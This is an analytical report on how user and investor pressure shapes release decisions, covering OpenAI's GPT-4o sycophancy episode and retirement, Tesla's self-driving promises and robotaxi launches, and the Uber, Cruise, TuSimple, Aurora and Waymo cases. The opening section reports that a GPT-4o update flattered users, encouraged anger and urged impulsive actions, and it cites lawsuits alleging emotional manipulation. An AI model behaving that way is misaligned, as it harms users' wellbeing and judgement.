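The clearest evidence that users can change a release decision comes from an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used to train the model. Small-scale trials suggested that users liked the result, but some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy (excessive agreeableness), and it released the update because of the positive signals from users.

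The updated model flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the decision to launch as "the wrong call". This account doesn't reflect very well on the company, though a company explaining its own mistake may choose a convenient version of events. The users in the trial weren't campaigning for anything, but OpenAI gave their approval more weight than the doubts of people whose job was to notice problems.

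On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without a transition period. Users protested under the tag #keep4o. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote, "ok, we hear you all on 4o", and promised to bring it back for Plus subscribers (Willison, 2025). He also admitted that OpenAI had "underestimated" how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*. The Tesla record has no equally direct example of a company reversing a decision because users objected.

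It is less clear whether affection or money mattered more. Ticong (2025) reported in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* that subscribers were cancelling, and OpenAI restored the model only for people who paid. Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English-language #keep4o posts from nine days that August in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or similar tasks. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show what vocal protesters wanted but little about ChatGPT's other users.

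The GPT-4o that OpenAI brought back wasn't the version it had withdrawn in April, and people had already used the model for 15 months. Still, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI said GPT-5 had reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. If so, the users most affected by a model's fault could be the ones who campaign hardest to keep the model.

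OpenAI gave in to users on access to GPT-4o but kept at least one safeguard they opposed. In September it confirmed that ChatGPT could switch sensitive or emotional conversations to another model, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. Users petitioned against the switching, but OpenAI continued it, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位's history of the campaign, *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026).

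Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any retirement. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later. OpenAI (2026) said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that their feedback had shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Campaigners said the figure was misleading because free users couldn't select GPT-4o and the system kept switching other users to different models. In its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), the movement accused OpenAI of breaking its promises. OpenAI retired the model on schedule. Two weeks later, about thirty people held a vigil outside its San Francisco office, and by October a petition to keep GPT-4o had 23,930 signatures.

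By then families had sued OpenAI, and seven lawsuits filed in November 2025 alleged that GPT-4o manipulated users' emotions. OpenAI didn't mention the suits in its retirement notice, so it's unclear whether they affected the decision. OpenAI also had less reason to keep the model, since few people used it and newer models had gained some of the qualities they liked.

Some supporters now want OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's weights, the numbers that would let anyone run the model. In July 2026 a coalition argued that this would be safe because OpenAI's 2024 report had rated GPT-4o low-risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy. Those ratings don't cover emotional dependence, the subject of the lawsuits. OpenAI hadn't responded by October. It plans to end developers' access to GPT-4o on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

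## Tesla's self-driving dates, 2016 to 2026

Tesla has promised unsupervised driving for a decade, usually through Elon Musk and with a date attached. In that time it has released several versions of its driving software and started a robotaxi service. The dates of these promises and releases are easy to find, but dating any evidence that the cars were ready is much harder, because Musk tends to predict when they will be ready without saying what test result would show it.

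### Promises and results

Jalopnik's *Elon Musk Has Been Promising Self-Driving Cars For 10 Years* collects Musk's forecasts from 2013 onwards. The main ones since 2016 are listed below, along with later promises from Tesla's calls and meetings with investors.

| Date and setting | Promise | Result by the promised date |
|---|---|---|
| October 2016, press call | A car drives itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | No such drive |
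| April 2017, TED talk | A coast-to-coast drive in November or December | No such drive |
| February 2018, earnings call | The same drive within three to six months | No such drive |
| April 2019, investor day | Over a million cars that nobody needs to watch by mid-2020 | Drivers still had to watch the road |
| July 2020, Shanghai AI conference | Basic functions for Level 5 driving that year | A small trial of supervised city driving |
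| 2021 | Fully self-driving cars in 2022 | Supervised driving only |
| October 2022, earnings call | Supervised test software for all North American buyers by year-end | Released on 24 November |
| January 2025, earnings call | Paid unsupervised rides in Austin in June | Paid rides from 22 June, with a monitor in each car |
| July 2025, earnings call | Robotaxis for half the US population by year-end | Service in Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area, with a human in each car |
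| October 2025, earnings call | No safety drivers in most of Austin by year-end | Empty test cars only |
| January 2026, investor presentation | Robotaxis in seven more metro areas by the end of June | Two of the seven |
| October 2026, earnings call | Unsupervised driving in customers' cars, inside robotaxi zones, by the second quarter of 2027 | Not yet due |
| December 2026, shareholder meeting | Unsupervised driving that works everywhere on Earth in 2027 | Not yet due |

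The deadlines for eleven of these promises have passed. Tesla fully kept one, which concerned software that a driver must supervise. The list includes Musk's most prominent dates, but it isn't a random sample, because journalists have more reason to collect his failures than his successes.

Musk's stated confidence has been a poor guide to when Teslas will drive themselves. In 2019 he said he was "certain" that a Tesla would be able to pick up its owner in a car park and drive all the way to a destination without intervention that year. In December 2026 he was 99% confident that Teslas would drive themselves worldwide in 2027. He also said he would be "shocked" if the software didn't work everywhere that year, but that its availability would depend on regulators, according to trend.at's *Tesla sollen laut Musk 2027 weltweit autonom fahren können* (2026). This makes the promise hard to check,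 because Musk can still say that the software works in Germany if the country has not approved it by the end of 2027.

### With the owner at the wheel

In October 2016 Tesla began fitting new cars with cameras and computers that it said would be enough for full self-driving, and it sold the future software as an option. It also published a video of a Model X that seemed to drive itself. According to Jalopnik, a Tesla engineer later testified that he had helped stage the video with Musk's full knowledge. The promise brought Tesla sales and publicity, but the company did not release unsupervised software to customers.

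The 2019 promise was closer to a safety claim, because Musk told investors that the cars would soon be so reliable that "no one needs to pay attention". Within two weeks Tesla had raised more than $2 billion by selling shares and convertible bonds. Stein's model predicts that a company about to sell shares will care most about its current share price, and a forecast of a million robotaxis could only help that price. But Tesla let the mid-2020 date pass without declaring its cars safe to operate without a driver.

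Tesla did meet its date for the wide release of its test software, FSD Beta. Until then, only selected owners and drivers with high safety scores had it. In October 2022 Musk promised it to every North American buyer by the end of the year. Tesla released it five weeks early and dropped the safety-score requirement. Drivers still had to watch the road and take over when necessary. Owners drove about 86 million miles with the software in 2021 and 2022, according to yearly figures that Teslarati (2026), a site for Tesla enthusiasts, took from the company's safety page.

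Less than three months after the wide release, Tesla recalled 362,758 cars to update their software. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, had found that the software could drive straight on from a turn-only lane or pass a stop sign without stopping fully. The sequence fits the expectation account quite well, since Tesla promised a date, removed a limit on who could use the software, released it on time and then had to fix it. However, trial drivers had already used the same software with these faults for two years, so Tesla may simply have thought that an attentive driver could handle them.

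### Austin, with and without monitors

Tesla met its promised June 2025 start date in Austin by changing what it released. The service opened with about a dozen cars, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Tesla limited the service to a small part of the city and put a monitor in each car. The monitors meant that Tesla was making a much weaker safety claim than Musk had promised, so it could meet the date without first showing that the cars were safe on their own.

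Longport (2025) reported that by the October earnings call, the Austin cars had covered more than 250,000 miles and Musk expected them to need no safety drivers in most of the city by the end of the year. In mid-December, a bystander's video showed a Tesla driving through Austin with nobody inside. Musk confirmed that testing was under way, and Jalopnik's *Elon Musk Says Tesla Robotaxis Without Safety Monitors Are Now Testing* (2025) described this as delivering on his promise. That description was generous, because these cars carried no passengers.

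The first paying customers rode without a monitor on 22 January 2026, three weeks after the deadline and less than six weeks after the video. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, wrote that only "a few" cars would be unsupervised at first and that the proportion would rise, according to TTNews' *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Drivers Start in Austin* (2026). On the earnings call six days later, Tesla described these paid rides as "randomly selected" (AllMind, *Q4 2025 Tesla Inc Earnings Call*). By then, a second vehicle no longer followed the cars, according to VectorShift's summary of the call. Tesla kept the limited service area and the remote operators.

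Tesla's robotaxis had driven just over 600,000 paid miles by that call, Tesla North's *Tesla Q4 Earnings* (2026) reported, and Tesla had reported no deaths. With zero deaths in 600,000 miles, the 95% upper limit on the death rate is 3 divided by 600,000, or 500 deaths per 100 million miles, about 460 times the human rate. This limit applies to cars with a human monitor aboard, because Tesla had only just begun to carry passengers without one. No company could have passed the death test with so small a fleet, so failing it isn't evidence that Tesla was reckless. But Tesla must have based its decision on something other than its record of deaths in Austin, such as simulations, near misses or the performance of customers' cars.

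Tesla's robotaxis have had enough crashes to estimate a crash rate. Tesla had reported 14 in Austin by February. Fortune (2026) estimated that the cars had driven 800,000 miles by mid-January, which works out to one crash every 57,000 miles. Tesla's own total suggests somewhat fewer miles. According to Tesla's safety report, an average American driver has a minor collision every 229,000 miles, so human drivers would have had three or four over the same distance. Fortune used a federal estimate of one crash every 500,000 miles and put the robotaxis' crash rate at eight times the human rate.

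Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Given the 14 crashes observed, the expected number for the same cars over the same distance is between about 8 and 23, well above four. Differences in reporting could explain much more of the gap, because companies must tell NHTSA about minor contacts that an ordinary driver would never report. *Rise of the machines*, a study of crashes involving highly automated vehicles, adjusted for this by using each incident's description to judge whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Dividing one total by another cannot make that adjustment for Tesla.

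The crash details support some caution about Fortune's comparison. By mid-May Tesla had reported 17 incidents, of which 13 involved only property damage and one sent someone to hospital, according to Basenor's *Tesla Robotaxi Austin Safety Record* (2026), a blog by a seller of Tesla accessories. In several of them, inattentive drivers had hit the robotaxi. But a monitor was present in all 17, and monitors may have prevented other crashes. Remote help also brings risks. In July Tesla reported a crash that it classed as a remote-operator collision, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*.

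### Six cities and a car without pedals

Tesla began unsupervised rides in Dallas and Houston in April 2026. It told investors in its *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) that safety remains its top priority. By the July earnings call, customers had travelled 2.5 million miles in its robotaxis, but only 380,000 without a safety monitor, according to The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026). An analyst on the call asked why Tesla still had dozens of robotaxis rather than hundreds.

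The day before that call, Tesla announced that its service had opened in Tampa and Orlando, after opening in Miami earlier in July. Several analysts had just written about how slowly the service was growing. The new service areas in Florida left out the city centres, so Tesla could add cities to its list while exposing few people to the cars.

Most of these launches came shortly before an earnings call. Tesla removed the first monitors in Austin six days before one. Dallas and Houston opened in April before that month's results, and the three Florida cities opened in July before the next ones. If each pair of cities counts as one launch, four launches fell between the start of a results month and the earnings call, a window that covers about a quarter of the year. A fifth, in September, fell outside it. If the dates were random, the chance of at least four out of five landing in the window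 would be just under 2%.

That calculation is easy to overrate, because anyone who searches a short list of dates for a pattern will probably find one, and the launches weren't independent. Many companies also plan their engineering by the quarter, so the pattern could have arisen without pressure from investors, as the December rush in drug approvals did.

The September launch was the two-seat Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. A day after the first passengers rode in Austin, NHTSA said it was in contact with Tesla and evaluating the launch (Stanciuc, 2026, *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout*). The car also lacks the mirrors that federal rules typically require (NOTUS, 2026, *Feds Open Probe Into Elon Musk's Autonomous Taxis*). Tesla maintains that the rules on manual controls don't apply to it, but NHTSA seemed unconvinced, according to DaSilva's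 *Tesla Officially Launches Cybercab And Is Immediately Hit With NHTSA Safety Probe* (2026). Without controls, a passenger or monitor can't take over, so the Cybercab requires a stronger safety claim than a Model Y with an empty front seat.

The rest of the Austin fleet appeared to be running without monitors by August, according to *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026). Tesla's unsupervised total passed 1 million miles by early September, according to *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026), and was close to 2 million by the October earnings call. In July, Elluswamy had told analysts that the growth was "literally exponential" and hard for others to see because it was at an early stage. The next three months supported his claim, at least for miles driven.

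### Tesla's safety statistics

By late 2026, Tesla was advertising that the supervised system in customers' cars had nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. That figure reflects the owners' supervision as well as the software.

Crash rates also depend on the mix of roads. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter by a persistent critic of Tesla, reports that city driving rose from 36% to 42% of supervised miles between the company's reports of November 2025 and October 2026. It counts 414 city crashes with airbags deployed in the first nine months of 2026, up 186% on a year earlier, and 536 on motorways, up 160%, and concludes that crashes rose faster than miles. More city driving would account for some of that increase even if the software were no worse on any given street. But Tesla's favourable averages likewise benefit from easy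 motorway miles.

Teslarati's figures imply that owners passed 6 billion miles in the second half of 2025, shortly before the first rides without a monitor. Musk had expected regulators to want that many miles, so Tesla could fairly argue that it waited for the evidence it had asked for nine years earlier. But those miles came from many versions of the software, with humans ready to correct them, and NHTSA hadn't adopted 6 billion miles as a test.

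### What investors are paying for

Tesla's shares traded at more than 166 times expected earnings in July 2026, far above other carmakers and the largest technology companies, The Standard reported. Ehsan wrote in December that self-driving supports much of Tesla's $1.68 trillion market value, but did not say how much. Rallies' *Tesla Q4 EV Deliveries Drop 16% to 418,227* reported that Ark Invest, a fund manager known for large bets on Tesla, forecast that robotaxis could make up 90% of the company's value by 2029. It also reported that Dan Ives of Wedbush projected robotaxi service in 30 cities by the end of 2026. Tesla was in six metro areas in October.

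Ark's forecast comes from an enthusiast, and a valuation model can produce almost any split between robotaxis and the rest of the business. But if much of Tesla's share price depends on robotaxis, its managers face the problem Jensen described. They would lose a great deal by telling investors to stop expecting robotaxis.

Musk's pay adds to the pressure. In November 2025 shareholders approved an award of shares that he earns in stages over ten years. For each stage, Tesla must reach a set market value, from $2 trillion for the first to $8.5 trillion for the last, and meet a business target. The targets include 10 million active FSD subscriptions and 1 million robotaxis in commercial operation, along with vehicle deliveries, humanoid robots and profits. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) reports 1.48 million subscriptions, counted as the award defines them. Those customers have the supervised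 system, so Musk can make progress on the subscription target without removing drivers, but the robotaxi target requires removing them.

A ten-year award gives Musk little reason to bring a launch forward by three weeks, especially if an accident could set the programme back by years. The award's first market-value target gives him more reason, because in December 2026 Tesla's shares needed to rise by only about 19% to reach it.

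Share prices moved on robotaxi news, though the movements are hard to interpret. TTNews reported that on the day Musk announced rides without monitors, Tesla's shares rose by as much as 4%, while Uber and Lyft fell by more than 3% before recovering some of the loss. The opposite moves suggest that investors were reacting to the robotaxis, not just the wider market. A week later, Tesla's shares rose after it announced the seven-city plan, and Morningstar's *Tesla Earnings* raised its estimate of their value. Tesla was also promising to mass-produce robots, so these increases can't be attributed to the plan alone.

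In July 2026 Tesla's shares fell by about 4% before trading opened, after the company had reported a 57% fall in quarterly operating profit and executives had explained why the service was growing slowly. Investors may have been reacting to the drop in profit, to the company's caution, or to both. A few single-day price moves can't separate these effects, and they aren't an event study of the kind economists have run on AI releases.

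### Investigators, regulators and a jury

Most official findings against Tesla concern the supervised systems. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but can't order recalls, concluded in 2017 that Autopilot's design had allowed Joshua Brown to stop paying attention for long periods before his fatal crash in Florida. NHTSA closed its investigation of Autopilot in April 2024 after finding 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. It described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. Tesla had already recalled more than 2 million cars to strengthen driver warnings, and NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked.

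In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating the newer software in about 2.9 million cars, following reports that Teslas had run red lights and driven into the wrong lanes. The investigation isn't a finding of fault, but it was still open when Tesla removed its first monitors in Austin, where its cars used related software.

California's regulator has had the most visible effect on a release. It ruled that Tesla's product names were misleading, a decision Tesla is fighting in court. The state also requires companies that test without a driver to get a permit and file detailed reports. As of January 2026, Tesla hadn't applied for the permit, which Lambert attributes to the company's reluctance to release its data. Tesla's cars in the San Francisco Bay Area still have a human driver, while those in Texas and Florida, which require less, do not. Tesla may have practical reasons for starting near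 its Austin headquarters, but the contrast suggests that disclosure requirements can do more to delay a release than missed promises can do to speed it up.

The main jury verdict came in August 2025, when a federal jury in Miami held Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. A Model S on Autopilot had driven through a junction and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone. Tesla said it would appeal, arguing that the driver was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the system, and that no car of the time would have prevented the crash.

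The jury's decision concerned how Tesla had designed and presented a driver-assistance system, so it is weak evidence on whether the company removed its monitors too early in Austin. It does show that exaggeration can cost a company money, but $243 million is about 0.014% of Tesla's market value in December.

### The case for Tesla

Tesla's executives say they are holding back the service's expansion themselves. On the July 2026 call, finance chief Vaibhav Taneja said they wanted to solve problems, not all of them in the software, "in a smaller fleet in a controlled manner" before growing. Vehicle engineering head Lars Moravy pointed to rules that vary from city to city. Musk said he wanted to expand as fast as possible "without harm to anyone". Tesla's conduct was consistent with these statements, though a company could also make them to excuse a late product. Tesla missed its seven-city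 target by five cities, even though it could have met the target by putting one car in each city.

Musk showed similar restraint in December. Ehsan reports that, after making his forecast for the whole world, Musk said letting owners drive stuck cars remotely "would be dangerous functionality" to give everyone on the internet. Tesla had said in November that it would sell Cybercabs to individuals by the end of 2026, but Musk now told shareholders that the company was "a little bit slow" on this because the car has no controls.

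There is also good evidence that Musk believes his forecasts. He has made them to AI researchers and a TED audience as well as to investors, and he has spent heavily on them. In October 2025 he said the "clarity" he now saw on unsupervised driving made him confident in expanding production, according to the transcript in StatementDog's *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025). Tesla has since built a line that can make more than 125,000 Cybercabs a year. Musk would be unlikely to build it if he privately expected the software to fail, because people can't steer the cars themselves.

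Sincerity doesn't explain why Musk's errors are always too optimistic. A forecaster who was merely uncertain would sometimes be too pessimistic, and one who learned from mistakes would have become more cautious by the tenth. A 2021 memo by California's DMV gives a better explanation. It says that Tesla's director of Autopilot software, CJ Moore, told officials on a call that a tweet by Musk "does not match engineering reality" and that Musk was extrapolating from the rate of improvement. This is close to MacKenzie's certainty trough, with an honest chief executive who is far more certain than the engineers. It also means that Musk's sincerity would do little to prevent a premature release if he has the final say.

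### Which releases fit

The 2022 wide release best fits the view that investor expectations affect release decisions, because Tesla met a public date by removing a safeguard. The Tampa and Orlando announcement fits almost as well on timing, since it came a day before Tesla faced analysts who had been complaining about delay, though Tesla kept both service areas small.

The first rides without monitors, in January 2026, are a less clear case of Tesla missing a date rather than declaring its system safe to meet it. Musk had named the date before the tests with empty cars began, and the Austin record was too short to justify much confidence. But Tesla missed the date, and then started with a few cars. If it had been willing to declare the system safe simply to meet Musk's date, it could have done so on 31 December. The June 2025 launch only partly fits this pattern, since Tesla met the date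 by keeping a human in the car.

Promising a coast-to-coast drive, a million robotaxis in 2020 and fully self-driving cars in 2022 did not push Tesla into removing the driver. It let each date pass, and investors kept buying its shares. Unsupervised driving in customers' own cars is now so late that the promise can hardly be determining its timing. Tesla also had a strong reason to hold back, because releasing the system by mistake to more than a million customers would have done far more damage than releasing it to a few dozen robotaxis.

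On this record, promised dates seem to have influenced when Tesla took small, visible steps, but had much less influence on how many people it exposed to unsupervised cars. The alternative explanation for the timing of the small steps is that Tesla's engineers happened to finish their tests just before the company reported its financial results. Tesla could support that explanation by publishing its standard for removing the monitors, when it set that standard, and when the cars met it.

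## Uber, Cruise, TuSimple, Aurora and Waymo compared

Tesla is a listed company whose chief executive makes most of its promises himself. Five other developers had different owners and sources of money. Uber, which had its own self-driving unit, was losing money and preparing to go public. General Motors (GM) owned most of Cruise. TuSimple and Aurora, which developed self-driving lorries, both went public in 2021. Waymo's parent, Alphabet, had the money to wait. If investor pressure sets the timing of releases, Waymo should have been the most willing of the five to delay.

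### A ride for Uber's chief executive

Uber planned to open a self-driving car service in Arizona by December 2018, according to *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018). The company was losing money every quarter, and driverless cars could remove one of its biggest costs before a widely expected share listing.

Uber's cars were far from ready. 12 News, citing the New York Times, reported that they were struggling to meet a target of 13 miles between human interventions in Arizona. Waymo's cars had averaged about 5,600 miles between interventions in California. The two companies drove on different roads and may have counted interventions differently, but that can hardly explain a more than 400-fold gap.

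On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) found that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software variously classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, the software determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard once braking could no longer prevent a crash, and had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking. Uber relied on the human operator to intervene, but she was streaming a television show on her phone.

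The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture" for conditions that contributed to it. Uber's self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no dedicated safety manager. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors seldom checked the recordings. In the roughly ten months before the crash, they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed footage of the operator in the crash, who had completed the same route 73 times.

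In autumn 2017 Uber had also cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, over the objections of some employees. It told the NTSB that this let it run more cars, and that a new tablet had made the work simple enough for one person. Removing the second person was a small-scale release decision because it took away a human safeguard. The cars needed help about every 13 miles, so their performance gave no reason to reduce supervision.

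Business Insider interviewed seven current and former Uber employees and read internal documents. The employees said that leaders of the self-driving unit feared Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, would shut it down, and wanted to impress him with a smooth ride around April 2018. In November 2017, a product document allowed only one "bad experience" per ride at a planned year-end demonstration. Two days later, engineers announced that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard.

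The Uber engineers' email gave safety as the reason for the change. They thought sudden manoeuvres could cause crashes when other drivers weren't paying attention, and they expected the operator to deal with real emergencies. This reasoning depended on an alert operator, but Uber had removed the second operator only weeks earlier. One employee pointed out that gentler responses would also make the ride smoother. Engineers may have been considering the change for longer than the two days the timing suggests.

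These employees described pressure from a boss who could end the project and, less directly, from shareholders. The argument's third premise should therefore cover anyone who controls a developer's money. Some employees also received bonuses for reaching milestones quickly, though Uber said that only a few people got them and that it had since abolished them.

Khosrowshahi's ride never took place on public roads. Uber stopped testing after the crash and resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph and with two operators. In December 2020 it agreed to hand its self-driving unit to Aurora and invest $400 million in that company. By 2025 Uber was offering rides in Waymo's cars. Khosrowshahi said then that self-driving cars had to be about ten times safer than human drivers for people to trust them (Jones, 2025, *Uber CEO*).

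### Cruise before and after 2019

GM told investors in November 2017 that it expected to have self-driving cars on city streets in 2019. Fortune (2017) reported that its president, Dan Ammann, said passenger safety would be "the deciding factor" in when to remove the driver. *Cruise to raise $1.35 billion from SoftBank as it readies robotaxis* reports that SoftBank's Vision Fund invested $900 million in Cruise the following year and committed another $1.35 billion for when the cars were ready for commercial use. The second commitment gave Cruise a financial incentive to declare its cars ready.

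In July 2019 Cruise, by then led by Ammann, postponed the launch to do more testing, according to SiliconANGLE's *GM Cruise delays commercial robotaxi service until at least 2020* (2019). This is strong evidence that developers don't always declare their systems safe when money depends on it. But Cruise could afford the delay because it had raised $1.15 billion from investors two months earlier.

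GM's promises then grew. In October 2021 it told investors that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by the end of the decade (GM, 2021). Ammann left at the end of that year after arguing with GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, about when to list Cruise's shares, according to Mathews (2024). Kyle Vogt, a co-founder, took over. Within two months Cruise was inviting the public to ride in driverless cars in San Francisco, and Barra told shareholders that this brought the $50 billion closer, Fortune (2022) reported. SoftBank never paid the second instalment, according to IoT World Today's *GM Ups Stake in Cruise*, and GM bought SoftBank's stake.

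In September 2022 Vogt told a Goldman Sachs conference that Cruise would expand to Phoenix and Austin within 90 days and was aiming for $1 billion in revenue by 2025. Jin (2022) reported that Cruise had at most 70 driverless cars running at once. Cruise had also recalled 80 cars to update their software after a crash injured two people. The following January, GM (2023) told shareholders that Cruise had met its "commitment" to expand in San Francisco and quickly enter Phoenix and Austin. Vogt's plan had become an obligation within four months, much as Van Lente's theory would predict.

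Former Cruise employees disagree about whether the company's cars were ready. One told Mathews that they weren't ready and that the internal database showed too many unwanted incidents. Another said Cruise had tested the cars thoroughly before the 2022 launch, with billions of simulated miles, and had reduced or stopped the fleet when small problems appeared.

Several people told Mathews that Vogt became much more focused on growth in 2023. One said that Cruise had an internal revenue target of $150 million that year, and that Vogt was making deployment decisions "on the fly at night". Vogt declined to comment, and a single anonymous source is weak evidence for either claim. GM (2023) reported in its October letter to shareholders that Cruise lost $1.9 billion in the first nine months of the year. Revenue of $150 million would have covered little of that, so it would have mattered mainly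 as a sign of progress.

### What Cruise told regulators

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet, because its software had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision and had not detected her underneath.

Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how Cruise had dealt with regulators, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with a state commission. The report describes the accident as the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in more than 5 million miles. That was far too few miles to compare the cars' death rate with that of human drivers, and one bizarre accident doesn't prove that the cars were worse. Engineers were unlikely to discover this fault by waiting for it to occur on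 the road, but they might have found it by asking what the car should do if someone was trapped beneath it.

By the next morning more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. Cruise's staff met several agencies that day and decided to play a video of the accident without describing the dragging aloud. Poor internet connections probably kept officials in three of the meetings from seeing the video properly. Journalists saw a version that ended before the Cruise car hit the woman. Executives were preoccupied with proving that the Nissan had caused the accident, when Cruise wanted to expand in the city. When safety and engineering staff asked whether to ground the fleet, Vogt and the chief operating officer said the data didn't justify grounding it, according to Mathews.

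On 24 October 2023, GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, promoted Cruise's expansion on GM's earnings call. The same day, California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise soon took its whole US fleet off the road.

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not show that Cruise intended to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude. Its review did not cover the safety of the cars. In November 2024 Cruise admitted a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the agency's investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. That admission is hard to reconcile with the law firm's conclusion. But neither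 document shows that Cruise kept quiet because of GM's investors, and fear of bad press would explain its behaviour just as well.

Cruise paid a $500,000 criminal fine and, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*, $112,500 to the state utilities commission. The two payments together were less than Cruise lost every two hours that summer. Losing the permit did far more damage. Vogt resigned, and GM replaced most of the management, then stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024 after putting more than $10 billion into Cruise. Fortune (2024) reported that Barra blamed growing competition and the time and expense of expanding. By then the suspension had set Cruise back by more than a year.

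### Two listed lorry developers

TuSimple raised more than $1 billion when it listed its shares in April 2021, and promised investors a run with nobody aboard by the end of the year. On 22 December, one of its lorries drove 80 miles from Tucson to Phoenix without a human in the cab. A scout vehicle checked the road about five miles ahead, and police vehicles followed the lorry, along with another vehicle that could stop it.

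TuSimple met its promised date with nine days to spare. The escort was a sensible precaution, but it meant the safety claim was much narrower than "this lorry can drive itself". As with Tesla's launches, the dates alone can't show whether TuSimple chose the timing because of its promise or because of the evidence.

In April 2022 another TuSimple lorry, with a safety driver on board, veered left on a motorway near Tucson and hit a concrete barrier. The Wall Street Journal reported that August that the lorry had carried out a steering command about two and a half minutes old. TuSimple blamed human error, saying the crew had tried to switch on the system before it was ready. Federal regulators investigated. A driving system ought to reject an expired command even if the crew makes a mistake, so the crash casts some doubt on how mature the software had been the previous December. It doesn't show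 that the December lorry was in the same danger, because that lorry had no crew to restart the system midway.

TuSimple collapsed because of other troubles, so its case is weak evidence of how investors punish an early release. In October 2022 its board dismissed the chief executive, Xiaodi Hou, amid inquiries into the company's dealings with Hydron, a Chinese-backed lorry start-up. The shares lost nearly half their value in a day. TuSimple wound down its American business and left the Nasdaq exchange in early 2024.

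Aurora had the same kind of shareholders but behaved differently. It published the outline of its safety case in 2021 and later told investors how much of it was complete. It planned to launch driverless lorries in late 2023, then moved the date to the end of 2024, and in October 2024 moved it again to April 2025. Of the five companies, Aurora comes closest to the hypothetical shuttle company that misses its deadline while it waits for evidence. Its progress reports gave investors some way to interpret the delay, although Aurora was assessing its own progress.

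Aurora raised nearly $500 million by selling shares in August 2024, while the end-of-year date still stood. By Stein's reasoning, the October delay therefore cost Aurora less than a July delay would have. That doesn't mean Aurora already expected the delay when it sold the shares.

On 1 May 2025 Aurora announced that it had begun driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston. Its lorries had previously driven about 3 million miles under human supervision. That was too few to show much about the rate of fatal crashes, so Aurora had to rely on the rest of its safety case. About two weeks later it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of PACCAR, the lorry's manufacturer, which was concerned about prototype parts. Aurora maintained that the lorry didn't need the observer to operate safely.

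PACCAR, which built the lorry, may only have been protecting itself against a lawsuit when it asked for someone in the driver's seat. But Aurora had declared the lorry ready to run with that seat empty, and the two companies should have settled their disagreement in the months before launch.

### Waymo's missed dates and later growth

Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, was no better at forecasting than its rivals. In 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. Even with a rich parent company, Waymo later met a public date by releasing less than it had promised. It had promised a driverless service in 2018, but the paid service it opened near Phoenix that December still had a trained driver behind the wheel, much as Tesla's later service in Austin opened with safety monitors.

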